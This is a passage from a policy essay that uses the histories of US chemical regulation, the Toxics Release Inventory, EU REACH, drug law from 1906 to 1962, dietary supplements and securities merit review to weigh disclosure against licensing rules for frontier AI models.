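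Rules on existing chemicals have also returned to the courts. In 2024 the EPA issued a rule that would phase out most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. The Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule on September 15, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026), the judges held that the EPA must assess each use of a chemical separately and account for protective equipment where the record shows that workers wear it. They also held that the agency had again treated almost any risk as unreasonable and had not seriously considered alternatives to a ban. The agency lost for reasons rather similar to those in the 1991 decision, even though Congress had since removed the words on which that decision relied.

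The EPA's 2024 rule against chrysotile asbestos, the last type in commercial use in the United States, has survived so far. On November 19 the same court dismissed the challenges to it because neither the industry groups nor the unions and health organizations had shown they were entitled to sue. According to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026), the judges did not decide whether the EPA had exceeded its powers. The agency began considering action on asbestos under the act 45 years before it issued this rule.

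The EPA has delayed even reporting duties. It has postponed a rule that would make manufacturers report on their PFAS, and in August the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to bring the deadline forward (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). A separate rule requires companies to submit unpublished health and safety studies on certain chemicals, but the EPA has delayed those submissions until May 2027. It will probably not order further tests on five high-priority chemicals until it has read the studies, so the late disclosure also delays the next stage of control.

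### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies that also required certain plants to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and soil. By 2007 the list had 581 chemicals, according to GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007). Plants send the figures to the EPA and their state, and the EPA publishes them in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Officials cannot refuse a plant permission to operate because of the numbers it reports.

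The inventory addresses a narrower question than the 1976 act. A plant has to report how many pounds of a chemical it released, not whether the chemical is dangerous. But because every plant reports in the same unit, every year, under its own name, residents can compare factories and officials can see whether releases are rising.

GAO's 1994 review, *Toxic Substances*, found that reported releases had fallen by 1.7 billion pounds since 1988. The EPA used the figures in a voluntary program that asked companies to cut releases and transfers of selected chemicals by 33 percent and then 50 percent. By the EPA's own data, companies had already cut them by 40 percent. Industrial plants later reported 57 percent lower air releases in 2017 than in 2007, according to *EPA Data Says Industrial Toxin Release is Down* in the construction trade magazine ENR.

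It is harder to say how much of the reported reductions was real, or how much disclosure caused. GAO warned that it was difficult to tell whether the early reductions were valid and permanent. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton 2006) compared plants' reported air emissions with concentrations measured by nearby EPA monitors. Large reported drops did not always appear in the monitor readings. Monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so a mismatch at one site doesn't prove that a plant misreported, but the study is a good reason to be cautious about the reported totals.

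Even accurate figures would not show what releases would have been without the inventory, because nobody had tracked releases systematically before it began. Other factors also reduced releases. Electric utilities accounted for the largest share of the fall in air releases between 2007 and 2017, when many were switching from coal to gas and facing new emission limits.

The evidence that the inventory led to binding limits is weaker still. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, a study of what a series of EPA rules on toxic air pollution cost and achieved, traces the rules to Congress's 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. One of these rules, issued in 1998, covers pulp and paper mills. The inventory's figures may well have helped persuade Congress to pass the amendments, and the dates fit. But Congress had first told the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants in 1970, so it didn't need the inventory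 to discover the problem. The inventory probably gave lawmakers a usable measure of pollution, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have acted differently without it.

### Europe's rule of no data, no market

The European Union requires companies to supply data on many chemicals as a condition of selling them. GAO described the proposed rules in 2005, when the EU was still debating them. A company would have to register any chemical that it made or imported in quantities of one metric ton or more a year and supply information about it. From ten tons, it would also have to supply a safety assessment. The EU adopted the plan in 2006 as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making or selling a substance that they were required to register but have not. The rule covers old chemicals as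 well as new ones, though companies had until 2018 to register the last of the older substances.

Registration falls short of a license because the authorities check that a file is complete but don't have to find the chemical safe before the company sells it. Some especially hazardous substances need a separate authorization. Registration alone is therefore stricter than an American-style disclosure duty but milder than premarket approval. Applied to AI, the same rule would bar Tern from putting its model on the market on March 1 unless it had filed the results of tests specified by law, but no official would have to decide whether one success in fifty was low enough.

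Under the 1976 act, the EPA had to justify each demand for tests, and a company could keep selling a chemical without knowing its hazards. REACH bars a company from selling a chemical until it files the required data. A complete file can still contain poor studies, and regulators need time and staff to find them. Even so, American officials told GAO in 2005 that copies of companies' future filings in Europe and Canada would give them substantial data for improving their own models. They had already checked their predictions in 1993 against test results that companies submitted when notifying European authorities of new chemicals.

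### What made the data usable

The Toxics Release Inventory was useful because the law specified what companies had to measure. The notices for new chemicals were much less useful because each company sent whatever information it had. The state AI laws resemble those notices in this respect, because they let each developer choose its own tests. A lawmaker who wants to set a threshold later would learn more if every developer had to run some of the same tests and report the scores in the same form.

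Access also mattered. Outsiders could check the inventory because plants reported under their own names and the EPA had its own monitors. Nobody could check the notices this way, because they were partly confidential and often contained no measurements. The states' anonymized summaries of AI incidents will be more like the notices. Secrecy may be necessary when a report describes how to misuse a model, but then an official or auditor needs the power to see the original and repeat the test.

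Where the data were usable, regulators also had a legal opportunity to act on them. The EPA had little information about either new or old chemicals, but it did more about new ones because it could object before production began and treat missing data as a reason for caution. It had good evidence about asbestos but never met the burden of proof.

One large limitation of the comparison with AI is that the EPA started with 62,000 chemicals and received notices for hundreds more each year, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Officials could realistically read every report from those companies, question the engineers and repeat important tests, which the EPA could never have done for every chemical. Having so few companies would make the evidence easier to gather, but not easier to act on. The EPA spent ten years preparing the asbestos ban, even though it concerned a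 single substance.

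## How drug labeling rules became premarket approval

American drug law moved from labeling rules to premarket approval in 56 years. In 1906 Congress banned false labels, in 1938 it required companies to file safety tests before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it required them to wait for the government's approval. This is the clearest case of the sequence that some supporters of AI disclosure laws hope for, but it supports their plan only if the 1906 law helped bring about the later ones, and mass poisonings may have been the main cause.

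### Honest labels

The *Pure food act* (1906) took effect on January 1, 1907. It banned shipping a drug across state lines if its label was false or misleading "in any particular". Labels also had to state how much alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin or a few other listed substances the package contained. A company could sell a standard drug below its official strength if it printed the true strength on the bottle. Nobody had to test a medicine or tell the government about it before selling it. Federal chemists examined samples, and when they found a false label, a prosecutor could seek a fine of up to $200 for a first offense or ask a court to seize the goods.

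Harvey Wiley, the chemist who had campaigned for the law, expected this to be enough. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, he thought his chemists would explain violations to the offenders, who would then comply.

The Supreme Court soon narrowed the law. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the government had charged a man with shipping tablets and tonics that he knowingly and falsely sold as a cure for cancer. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, held that the act covered false statements about what a medicine was, and possibly its strength and purity, but not about what it could cure. He doubted that Congress had meant to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart". He also pointed out that Congress had left judgments about misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, which was well suited to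 assessing ingredients but hardly to assessing medical effects. Three justices dissented.

Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false and fraudulent claims about a drug's effects. The word "fraudulent" made the ban hard to enforce. The government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States*, so a seller who believed in a worthless medicine could escape. One company sold people with diabetes a horsetail weed extract called Banbar. The weed was harmless, but a patient who took it instead of insulin would die. The government prosecuted the producer under the amendment and lost.

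### The bill that left out a license

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, set out to replace the 1906 act. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill, recounts what followed in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* and admits to being a biased judge of the result.

The drafters were told to revise the law but keep its enforcement system, in which officials looked for violations after they had happened. Licensing was therefore outside their task. Cavers thought that licensing, if feasible, would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would never have passed it. Even the milder bill took five years and a day to get through Congress. Cavers also doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of a broad licensing system. Both doubts have close counterparts in the debate over AI.

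Makers of medicines and foods seldom defended the 1906 act as adequate. They asked for a few amendments and argued that a new statute would discard the court decisions that had settled the old one's meaning. According to Cavers, they wanted a law narrow enough to leave their business practices alone but respectable enough to persuade the public that Congress had acted. They nearly got one in 1935, when the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the government's power to seize a misbranded product in several places at once.

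The FTC also resisted the bill. It already policed advertising, with weak penalties, and did not want to share the job with the FDA, the successor to Wiley's bureau. The House majority leader said in 1936 that nobody had lobbied harder than the FTC on any bill in his 23 years in Congress. The FTC kept control of advertising.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history published by the FDA, the company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent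 out 633 shipments. It did not test whether the mixture was poisonous, though a few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have shown that it was.

The first shipments went out in early September. On October 11 doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The FDA heard about the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York. It sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, which they traced through sales slips, salesmen and local gossip. One inspector found a bottle on a patient's grave. They and state officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made.

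Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Cavers, writing soon afterward, gave a lower figure of at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90.

Massengill had broken no safety rule, because none existed. The FDA could seize the medicine only because an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, which made the label false. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal basis for the seizures. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* puts the company's fine for misbranding at $26,000. The label did not mention diethylene glycol, the poisonous ingredient, and did not have to, because the 1906 act had a fixed list of substances that labels had to name and the chemical was not on it.

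### The filing system of 1938

Before the end of 1937, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs. It would have required the maker of any drug not generally recognized as safe to get a license, in the form of an official finding that the drug was "not unsafe", before selling it. The Senate passed the bill without debate. Congress then put a similar proposal from the House into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938.

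The final version was milder than Copeland's. Under the text reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), a company had to file full reports of its safety tests, together with the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The application took effect automatically on the 60th day after filing, though officials could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day. To stop a drug, they had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order before the deadline.

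Officials could refuse the drug because the tests were inadequate or because they had too little information to tell whether it was safe, without having to prove that it was dangerous. This was the crucial difference from the chemicals law of 1976, which also gave officials a fixed period to object but did not require companies to run tests. Under a rule like the one for drugs, Tern would file its network results about two months before March 1. It could release the model on schedule if the agency did nothing, but an official who thought fifty attempts were too few could refuse the release for that reason alone.

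FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* counts more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety data poor and told the company that its application was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more data, the 60-day review period restarted, and Kelsey again found the application inadequate. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The German manufacturer stopped selling it in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

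Thalidomide harmed thousands of newborns outside the United States. The FDA identified 17 cases inside the country, according to its history *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. These happened even though the agency never approved the drug, partly because the 1938 act exempted medicines that experts were still investigating. The drug company Merrell had used the exemption to give thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors. An AI rule that applies only at release would leave a similar gap, because it would not cover a model that a company is using or testing with selected customers before release.

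A drug bill was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had held long hearings on the drug industry, especially its prices, and his original bill included price controls. Congress dropped the price controls and passed the rest unanimously. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* changed the default so that a company could sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless both agreed to a longer period. The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. Companies had to keep records of patients' experience after approval, and the government could require animal tests before doctors tried a new drug on people.

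| | 1906 act | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company files before selling a new drug | Nothing | Safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and label | The same, plus evidence that the drug works |
| Time for officials to decide | No review before sale | 60 days, extendable to 180 | 180 days to approve or offer a hearing, longer by agreement |
| If officials do nothing | The drug is on sale | The drug goes on sale | The drug stays off the market |
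| Main reason to stop a drug | A false label or impure contents | The company hasn't shown that it is safe | The company hasn't shown that it is safe and effective |

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under the weaker law of 1938, so the American case doesn't show that her agency needed the stronger law to refuse a bad drug. But that outcome depended on an alert official objecting before every deadline. If she had missed one, the drug could have gone on sale.

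### A method that could settle the question

Congress could demand proof that drugs worked because researchers had a way to produce it. The 1962 law defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including trials on patients. In a controlled trial, researchers give the drug to one group and a dummy pill or an older treatment to a similar group, and compare the results.

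A drug trial can measure the outcome an official cares about, such as whether patients recover. Suppose 100 of 200 patients recover with the drug and 70 of 200 recover without it. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large between the groups would arise by chance about once in 400 trials. The official can decide in advance how small that probability must be for her to approve the drug. She still has to weigh its side effects and ask whether the patients in the trial resemble those who will take it.

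Frontier AI has no equivalent of the clinical trial yet. A statistician can calculate how likely it is that Tern's improved test score was luck, but nobody can calculate from that score how often criminals will break into real networks, because the testers could not sample future attackers the way a trial samples patients.

Methods for testing drugs were much less developed in 1906, when Congress chose labeling rules. Holmes's remark about regions where opinions are far apart was a fair description of medicine at the time. The labeling law may therefore not explain part of the delay before premarket approval. According to the FDA's history of clinical trials, some of the testing standards the agency later enforced began as voluntary standards set by the American Medical Association and the bodies that publish official drug lists.

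### What caused each step

Carpenter and Sin observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulation follows tragedy. Disasters explain the timing of both drug laws well. Cavers considered the sulfanilamide deaths directly responsible for the new-drug clause, which appeared in none of the main bills before the deaths. But he also thought Congress would have passed some food and drug law anyway.

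Earlier poisonings had not changed the law. In 1937 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminded the public that a drug called dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people some years before and was still doing so. The painkiller cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage. The autumn of 1937 was different because one company's product killed more than a hundred people within weeks, while a bill on the subject was already in Congress. There was also a bill already in Congress in 1962. Advocates of AI licensing who expect a disaster to increase support for it would do well to draft a bill beforehand.

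Evidence gathered under the earlier law mattered less than the sequence requires, at least in the first step. The 1906 act produced no safety reports, and it was doctors and a private laboratory who discovered that diethylene glycol was killing people. The act did leave the FDA with a collection of products it had no power to act against, including dangerous cosmetics, useless cures and deceptive packages. During the 1930s the agency displayed them in an exhibit that a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". The exhibit helped bring about reform by showing where the law failed, as the chemical notices did before the reform of 2016.

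Evidence is a more plausible cause of the second step. Thalidomide was a safety disaster, and it did not show that companies should have to prove their drugs worked. That demand came out of Kefauver's hearings, and by then the government had received thousands of files showing how companies tested their products. But the 1938 act, under which companies sent in those files, was already much stronger than a disclosure duty.

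Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), reviewed in Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, makes the case for agency capacity. It follows FDA officials as they used each opportunity to extend their influence over the drug industry. Carpenter argues that reviewers were weighing effectiveness before Congress told them to. They had reason to, since whether a toxic drug is safe enough depends on how much it helps the patient. On this account, the 1962 law partly ratified existing agency practice.

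The FDA's capacity also helps explain why the disasters led to a license rather than something milder. FDA officials supplied most of the ideas for the 1933 bill, drawing on their experience enforcing the old law. Their search for the elixir in 1937 showed the country that the agency was competent but had inadequate powers. If the FDA had bungled the search, or if Kelsey had approved thalidomide, Congress might have been less willing to trust the agency with more power.

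The agency learned different skills under different laws, though. Labeling work trained chemists to analyze samples and inspectors to trace shipments, and the agency used those skills to recover the elixir. Officials learned to judge safety data and refuse applications only after 1938, when they began receiving them. If AI follows the same pattern, officials who read transparency reports will learn to enforce a law and argue for a better one, but not to refuse a model.

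### Whether labels sped up or delayed approval

The best evidence that the labeling law caused delay is the long period without reform after 1912. Cavers writes that successive administrations ignored criticism of the act from the FDA and outside experts, and that the public didn't know how little the law protected it. Books that exposed the industry, including the 1933 bestseller *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, finally changed this. The law itself may have helped mislead the public. A customer who read on Johnson's cancer tablets that the government act guaranteed them could easily have thought that someone had checked them.

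Congress required licenses for some medical products before it passed the first general drug labeling law in 1906. In 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis, it required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold federal licenses, without first imposing labeling rules. Supporters of disclosure can argue that licensing was not an option in 1906, and this precedent counts against them. But Cavers's account of 1933 makes their argument plausible, and regulating all medicines would have been much harder than regulating this small field.

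The 1906 act also lacked the most harmful feature of the tobacco case, a bar on stricter state rules, so the drafters of the 1938 act had no such bar to remove. The 1906 act even required federal prosecutors to act on evidence from state health officials.

The labeling law probably delayed the start of reform by making the problem look solved. It did little to make Congress want licensing, but it probably improved the licensing system Congress eventually created by providing an experienced agency. Nobody can say how many years the two effects added or saved.

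### The cost of acting late, and the cost of the license

By 1962 companies had been selling new drugs for 24 years without having to prove they worked. The 1962 amendments treated drugs cleared under the 1938 system as approved, and the FDA could not withdraw them for lack of evidence that they worked until two years had passed. The agency then asked panels from the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the FDA had acted on about 3,400 products and found roughly 1,050 of them ineffective.

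The review was slow partly because companies fought it. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*, a 1970 federal trial court decision, confirmed that the FDA could withdraw approvals granted before 1962. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a procedure that let the agency skip a full hearing when a company could not point to any proper study. In another case the court decided that year, the maker of drugs containing citrus bioflavonoids had submitted no controlled studies, arguing that a clause protecting certain older products exempted it from doing so. That clause did permanently exempt some medicines that had been sold without ever needing an application.

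Patients therefore spent money on ineffective drugs, and sometimes went without better treatment, for up to two decades after Congress changed the rule. If AI licensing came late, models released before it might not stay in use that long, because developers replace their models within months, though people could keep using downloaded copies.

The license also had a drawback. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since 1962. He calculated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

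Other economists have questioned both steps. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that research productivity had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused some but not all of the fall. Peltzman also inferred the value of drugs from what doctors prescribed. That works only if doctors soon notice when a drug is useless, but the later review found that they had kept prescribing hundreds of ineffective products. Peltzman's basic point still holds, because counts of poisonings leave out patients who die for want of a drug that nobody developed.

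The new-drug section of the 1938 act required adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" and didn't mention animals, so officials were free to change the method as science improved. A more recent paper, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, argues that Congress, in its haste after the elixir deaths, committed drug development to animal tests that predict human reactions poorly. But if animal testing became entrenched, that was due more to the habits of the agency and the industry than to the act's wording. Drafters of an AI law could borrow that wording instead of naming particular tests.

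### Dietary supplements

In 1994, Congress chose to regulate vitamins, herbs and similar products through notification and labels, and that system has lasted. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act, a company doesn't have to show that a supplement is safe or effective before selling it. If the product contains an ingredient that was not on the American market before October 15, 1994, the company must usually send the FDA evidence of safety 75 days before selling it, but doesn't need approval. The label may claim that the product supports a normal bodily function if it also states that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. The FDA must prove that a supplement is unsafe to remove it from the market on those grounds.

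Scott Gottlieb, then the head of the FDA, said in 2019 that the dietary supplement market had grown from about 4,000 products and $4 billion in sales in 1994 to more than 50,000 products and $40 billion.

The supplement system stayed in place even after reports linked ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, to more than 100 deaths. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra in 1997 and banned it in 2004. Two years later Congress required supplement companies to report serious injuries, which added another disclosure duty without moving toward approval. In 2022 Senators Richard Durbin and Mike Braun proposed that companies at least give the FDA a list of their products and ingredients, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

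Supplements did not follow medicines into premarket approval, partly because the ephedra deaths came one at a time over years, often among people with other health problems, and so never had the impact of a hundred poisonings in one autumn. The ephedra ban also removed the worst product, which made further reform less urgent. The industry had its customers' support as well. Opponents of the 1933 drug bill had claimed that it would take away Americans' right to treat themselves, and Cavers thought their examples absurd. Sixty years later supplement makers used much the same argument, and large numbers of their customers wrote to Congress to support them.

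The size of the supplement market now also makes licensing harder to introduce. The FDA needed about two decades to review 3,400 older drugs, and a supplement license would begin with more than ten times as many products. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so lawmakers who waited to require licenses would not face a backlog on that scale. They might well face opposition from customers, however, because a license that delays or withdraws a model affects everyone who relies on it.

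## How disclosure displaced merit review in securities law

Securities law moved away from licensing and toward disclosure, the opposite direction from drug law. In 1911 Kansas gave an official the power to block the sale of stocks and bonds he thought were a bad deal for buyers, even if the company described them honestly. Many other states adopted this approach, called merit review. Congress chose disclosure for federal law in 1933, and in 1996 it barred the states from judging the merits of most large offerings. The federal rule has lasted more than 90 years without becoming a licensing requirement. It is the closest precedent for the outcome that critics of AI disclosure laws fear, though it may have lasted partly because it worked.

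### The Kansas law and its imitators

Joseph Dolley, the Kansas bank commissioner, had been a grocer and then a banker in a town of 277 people, where neighbors came to him for financial advice. *Blue Sky, or Buyer Beware* (Ress, 2023) recounts how one neighbor sold his farm and put the money into New Mexico land that was supposedly about to be irrigated. When no dividends came, he went to look and found that the land lay up a bare mountainside. A lawsuit could at best have recovered his money. The Legal History Blog (2023) quotes a judge's remark that a private claim could "in no wise act as a preventative".

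Dolley's law required a company to file its business plan, contracts, a copy of the securities and a financial report, and then wait for his permission. According to Wisconsin DFI's *A Brief History of Securities Regulation*, the law barred companies whose plans were "unfair, unjust, inequitable or oppressive" and investments that did not "promise a fair return". Selling without a permit could bring 90 days in jail, and lying in the filings could bring up to ten years in prison.

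Some of the offerings Dolley refused were plainly fraudulent. When an Oklahoma promoter claimed to have invented a revolutionary battery, Dolley asked university engineers to examine it, and they called it an "absolute fake". But he also turned down an unbuilt railroad whose forecast of heavy traffic from a thinly settled region may have been merely optimistic. He thought founders should risk their own money first and sales agents should keep no more than 15 percent of what buyers paid, when many kept 30 to 50 percent. His approval didn't guarantee success. The Kansas Casualty and Surety Company won permission in 1912, sold shares to about 950 people and closed within a decade.

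The system worked best when companies applied for permits. A promoter named Don Moun Day sold Kansans contracts for five-acre plots in New Mexico for two years without one. He had paid $165 for an option to buy the land at $4 an acre, and he charged $40. In 1913, Carl Peterson, head of the bank commissioner's securities department, went to New Mexico and discovered that the option had expired and that someone else had rights to nearly all the water. Post office inspectors found that by then Moun Day had taken money by mail from almost 600 people in twenty states and territories. Kansas could stop his sales within the state but could not protect buyers elsewhere.

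Ress counts eleven states that copied the Kansas merit test within two years and nine more that passed narrower laws against fraud. Federal judges struck down several of the copies in 1914. The judges in the Michigan case objected that the law also kept "honest, valid, and safe" securities from experienced investors willing to take a risk. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that "it costs something to be governed" when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Michigan and Ohio laws in 1917.

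Critics have long argued that merit review deprived businesses of capital. Ress, who favors it, responds with census figures showing that manufacturers' capital grew by 129 percent in Kansas between 1909 and 1919, compared with 116 percent in New York and 130 percent in Massachusetts, both of which had rejected such laws. Many other things affected growth in these three states, so the comparison cannot settle the question, but the law evidently did not cripple industry in Kansas.

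### Why Congress chose disclosure in 1933

By 1933 the stock market had lost most of its value, and Senate hearings had revealed how banks sold bad securities to the public. State securities laws had not prevented these sales, partly because sellers could reach customers in other states by mail, as Moun Day had.

Congress considered merit review. Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the FTC, wrote the Roosevelt administration's first draft, which would have let officials revoke a company's registration if they found its business unsound. After the draft met strong objections, Sam Rayburn, who chaired the responsible House committee, turned to new drafters. They based their version on British company law and left out the power to revoke registration for unsoundness.

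President Roosevelt had told Congress that the government should do nothing that people might take as a guarantee that a security was sound. He wanted to supplement "buyer beware" with a duty on the seller to tell the truth. A federal merit test would also have given one office in Washington control over which companies could raise money anywhere in the country. Dolley had dealt with excessive commissions by refusing the offering, but some reformers thought publicity would work better. Louis Brandeis, by then a Supreme Court justice, had argued two decades earlier that bankers would find it hard to overcharge if they had to print their commissions in every prospectus.

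The Securities Act of 1933 was much stricter than today's AI disclosure laws. According to a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (1997), a company cannot sell registered securities until the agency declares its registration statement effective, and the statement must include independently audited accounts. Staff usually send any comments within 30 days, and the company must answer them. Investors can also sue over false statements. If AI law worked this way, Tern would need the agency to agree before March 1 that its test report was complete. But the agency could not refuse the release on the grounds that one success in fifty was too many.

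The 1933 act also let the states keep reviewing offerings themselves, so federal disclosure law and state merit review operated side by side for 63 years. Disclosure may have made the stricter state system seem less necessary, but Congress had to pass another law to end it.

### Kaiser-Frazer's stock in Michigan

In 1946 the Kaiser-Frazer Corporation, a new car company, wanted to sell stock to the public to compete with Ford, General Motors and Chrysler. Howard Warner, Michigan's securities commissioner, judged a price fair if it was no more than twenty times a company's annual earnings per share. Under that test, a company that expected to earn 50 cents a share could charge at most $10. Warner thought Kaiser-Frazer's price was too high for what the company said it could earn. He also disliked that its founders were asking the public for money after choosing not to invest their own. He banned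 the sale in Michigan.

The SEC allowed the sale outside Michigan. Its staff could ask whether the prospectus explained the competition and the company's prospects, but once the prospectus did so, the staff had no power to object to the price. Investors outside Michigan could read it and decide whether to buy. The company said it had no trouble selling the stock. According to Ress, the shares soon fell and never returned to the offering price.

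| | Merit-review state in 1946 | Federal registration | The same state after 1996, for a company listed on a major exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for officials before the sale | Is the offering fair to buyers? | Does the prospectus include every material fact? | None |
| If they think the price is too high | They can refuse the offering | They can ask for a clearer explanation | They cannot stop the sale |
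| If they find the prospectus false | They can refuse the offering | They can block or suspend the sale | They can bring a fraud case |
| Who can turn down a fully disclosed offering | The state, or each buyer | Each buyer | Each buyer |

Virginia used the same power to bar the first share offering of the DeLorean Motor Company, which collapsed a few years after federal officials had cleared it. But merit review also kept people out of good investments. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple Computer's first public offering because they looked too expensive. Individual cases can support either side, so a fair test would compare all the offerings that states refused with those they approved, and count both the losses that buyers avoided and the gains they missed.

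### How the 1996 act ended most merit review

By the 1990s about 40 states applied some form of merit review, and they disagreed about what was fair. Some required founders to put shares they had bought cheaply into escrow. Others capped share prices at 25 times earnings or limited the expenses of the sale. In the SEC's survey, one law firm described an offering in 15 states, three of which objected to the terms. The company could not satisfy two of those states and withdrew the offering there. Other companies complained that reviews took days in one state and weeks in another, and that small companies felt the cost most.

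The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 ended state registration and review for "covered securities", which included mutual funds and shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq's main market. States may not use the merits of these securities as a reason to limit their sale or attach conditions to it, as the law firm of Robert D. Mitchell explains. States can still collect fees, require copies of federal filings and prosecute fraud. They also kept their power over smaller offerings, such as shares quoted only on Nasdaq's market for small companies.

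The states had already given up much of this authority. Forty-one of them had adopted all or most of a model law from 1956 that exempted shares listed on the New York and American exchanges. For many large companies, the 1996 act confirmed an exemption they already had. But it also meant that a state such as Michigan could no longer repeal the exemption if its legislature decided after a crash that it had been a mistake.

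The exemption has since grown. *House Report 115-525* describes a 2017 bill to extend it from securities listed on a few named exchanges to any security that qualifies for the national market system, and Congress made a similar change in 2018. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the SEC proposed on May 19, 2026 to override state review for every offering registered with it, including unlisted ones. This would not require a new statute, because the 1996 act exempts sales to "qualified purchasers" and lets the SEC define the term. The proposal would define it to include anyone offered a registered security.

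The main products at stake are funds that own property or lend to smaller companies. Their shares do not trade on an exchange, so investors may find it hard to get their money out. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, says that at the end of 2025 publicly offered property funds held about $169 billion and publicly offered lending funds about $247 billion. It argues that state reviewers check for excessive fees and conflicts of interest, which federal reviewers do not, and that the SEC is misreading its power to define the term.

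Fund sponsors see the two reviews as duplication. AltsWire's *SEC Proposes Federal Preemption of State Merit Review* reports that sponsors have historically passed the cost on to small investors, and that state approval rules have kept some funds out of ordinary brokerage accounts. Ohio's regulator says state costs are generally less than 0.1 percent of an offering's total expenses. If that is right, access is a better argument for preemption than cost. NASAA's members would lose power under the proposal, so they have their own reasons to oppose it.

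Ress writes that states with merit powers rarely use them today, while NASAA describes regular scrutiny of fees and terms. Both can be true if sponsors change their terms to avoid a refusal. Even a rarely used power may therefore affect what companies offer, and a preemption clause would remove that effect too.

### Whether disclosure was the better policy

Economists have argued about whether mandatory disclosure helps investors since 1964, when George Stigler of the University of Chicago compared large new stock issues from 1923 to 1928, before the federal laws, with issues from 1949 to 1955. In both periods, the average new issue had fallen about 18 percent behind the market after one year. Stigler concluded that registration had done little to improve what companies sold to the public.

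Irwin Friend and Edward Herman disputed George Stigler's reading of his own figures. After three years, new stock issues from the 1920s trailed the market by about 44 percent, while those from the 1950s trailed it by only about 27 percent. Returns also varied much less in the later period. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the Securities Act of 1933, because the economy and the stock exchanges had changed so much between the two decades.

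In 1973 George Benston studied about 500 firms that were listed on the New York Stock Exchange when Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required regular reports from listed companies. He compared the firms that already published their sales figures, about three in five, with the rest over the same period. If the law gave investors valuable news, the shares of the second group should have behaved differently once those firms had to publish their sales. Benston found no meaningful difference and concluded that the requirement had brought investors little benefit. But his design could not detect benefits that both groups shared, such as greater trust in a market with new rules against manipulation, and sales were only one of many items that companies had to report.

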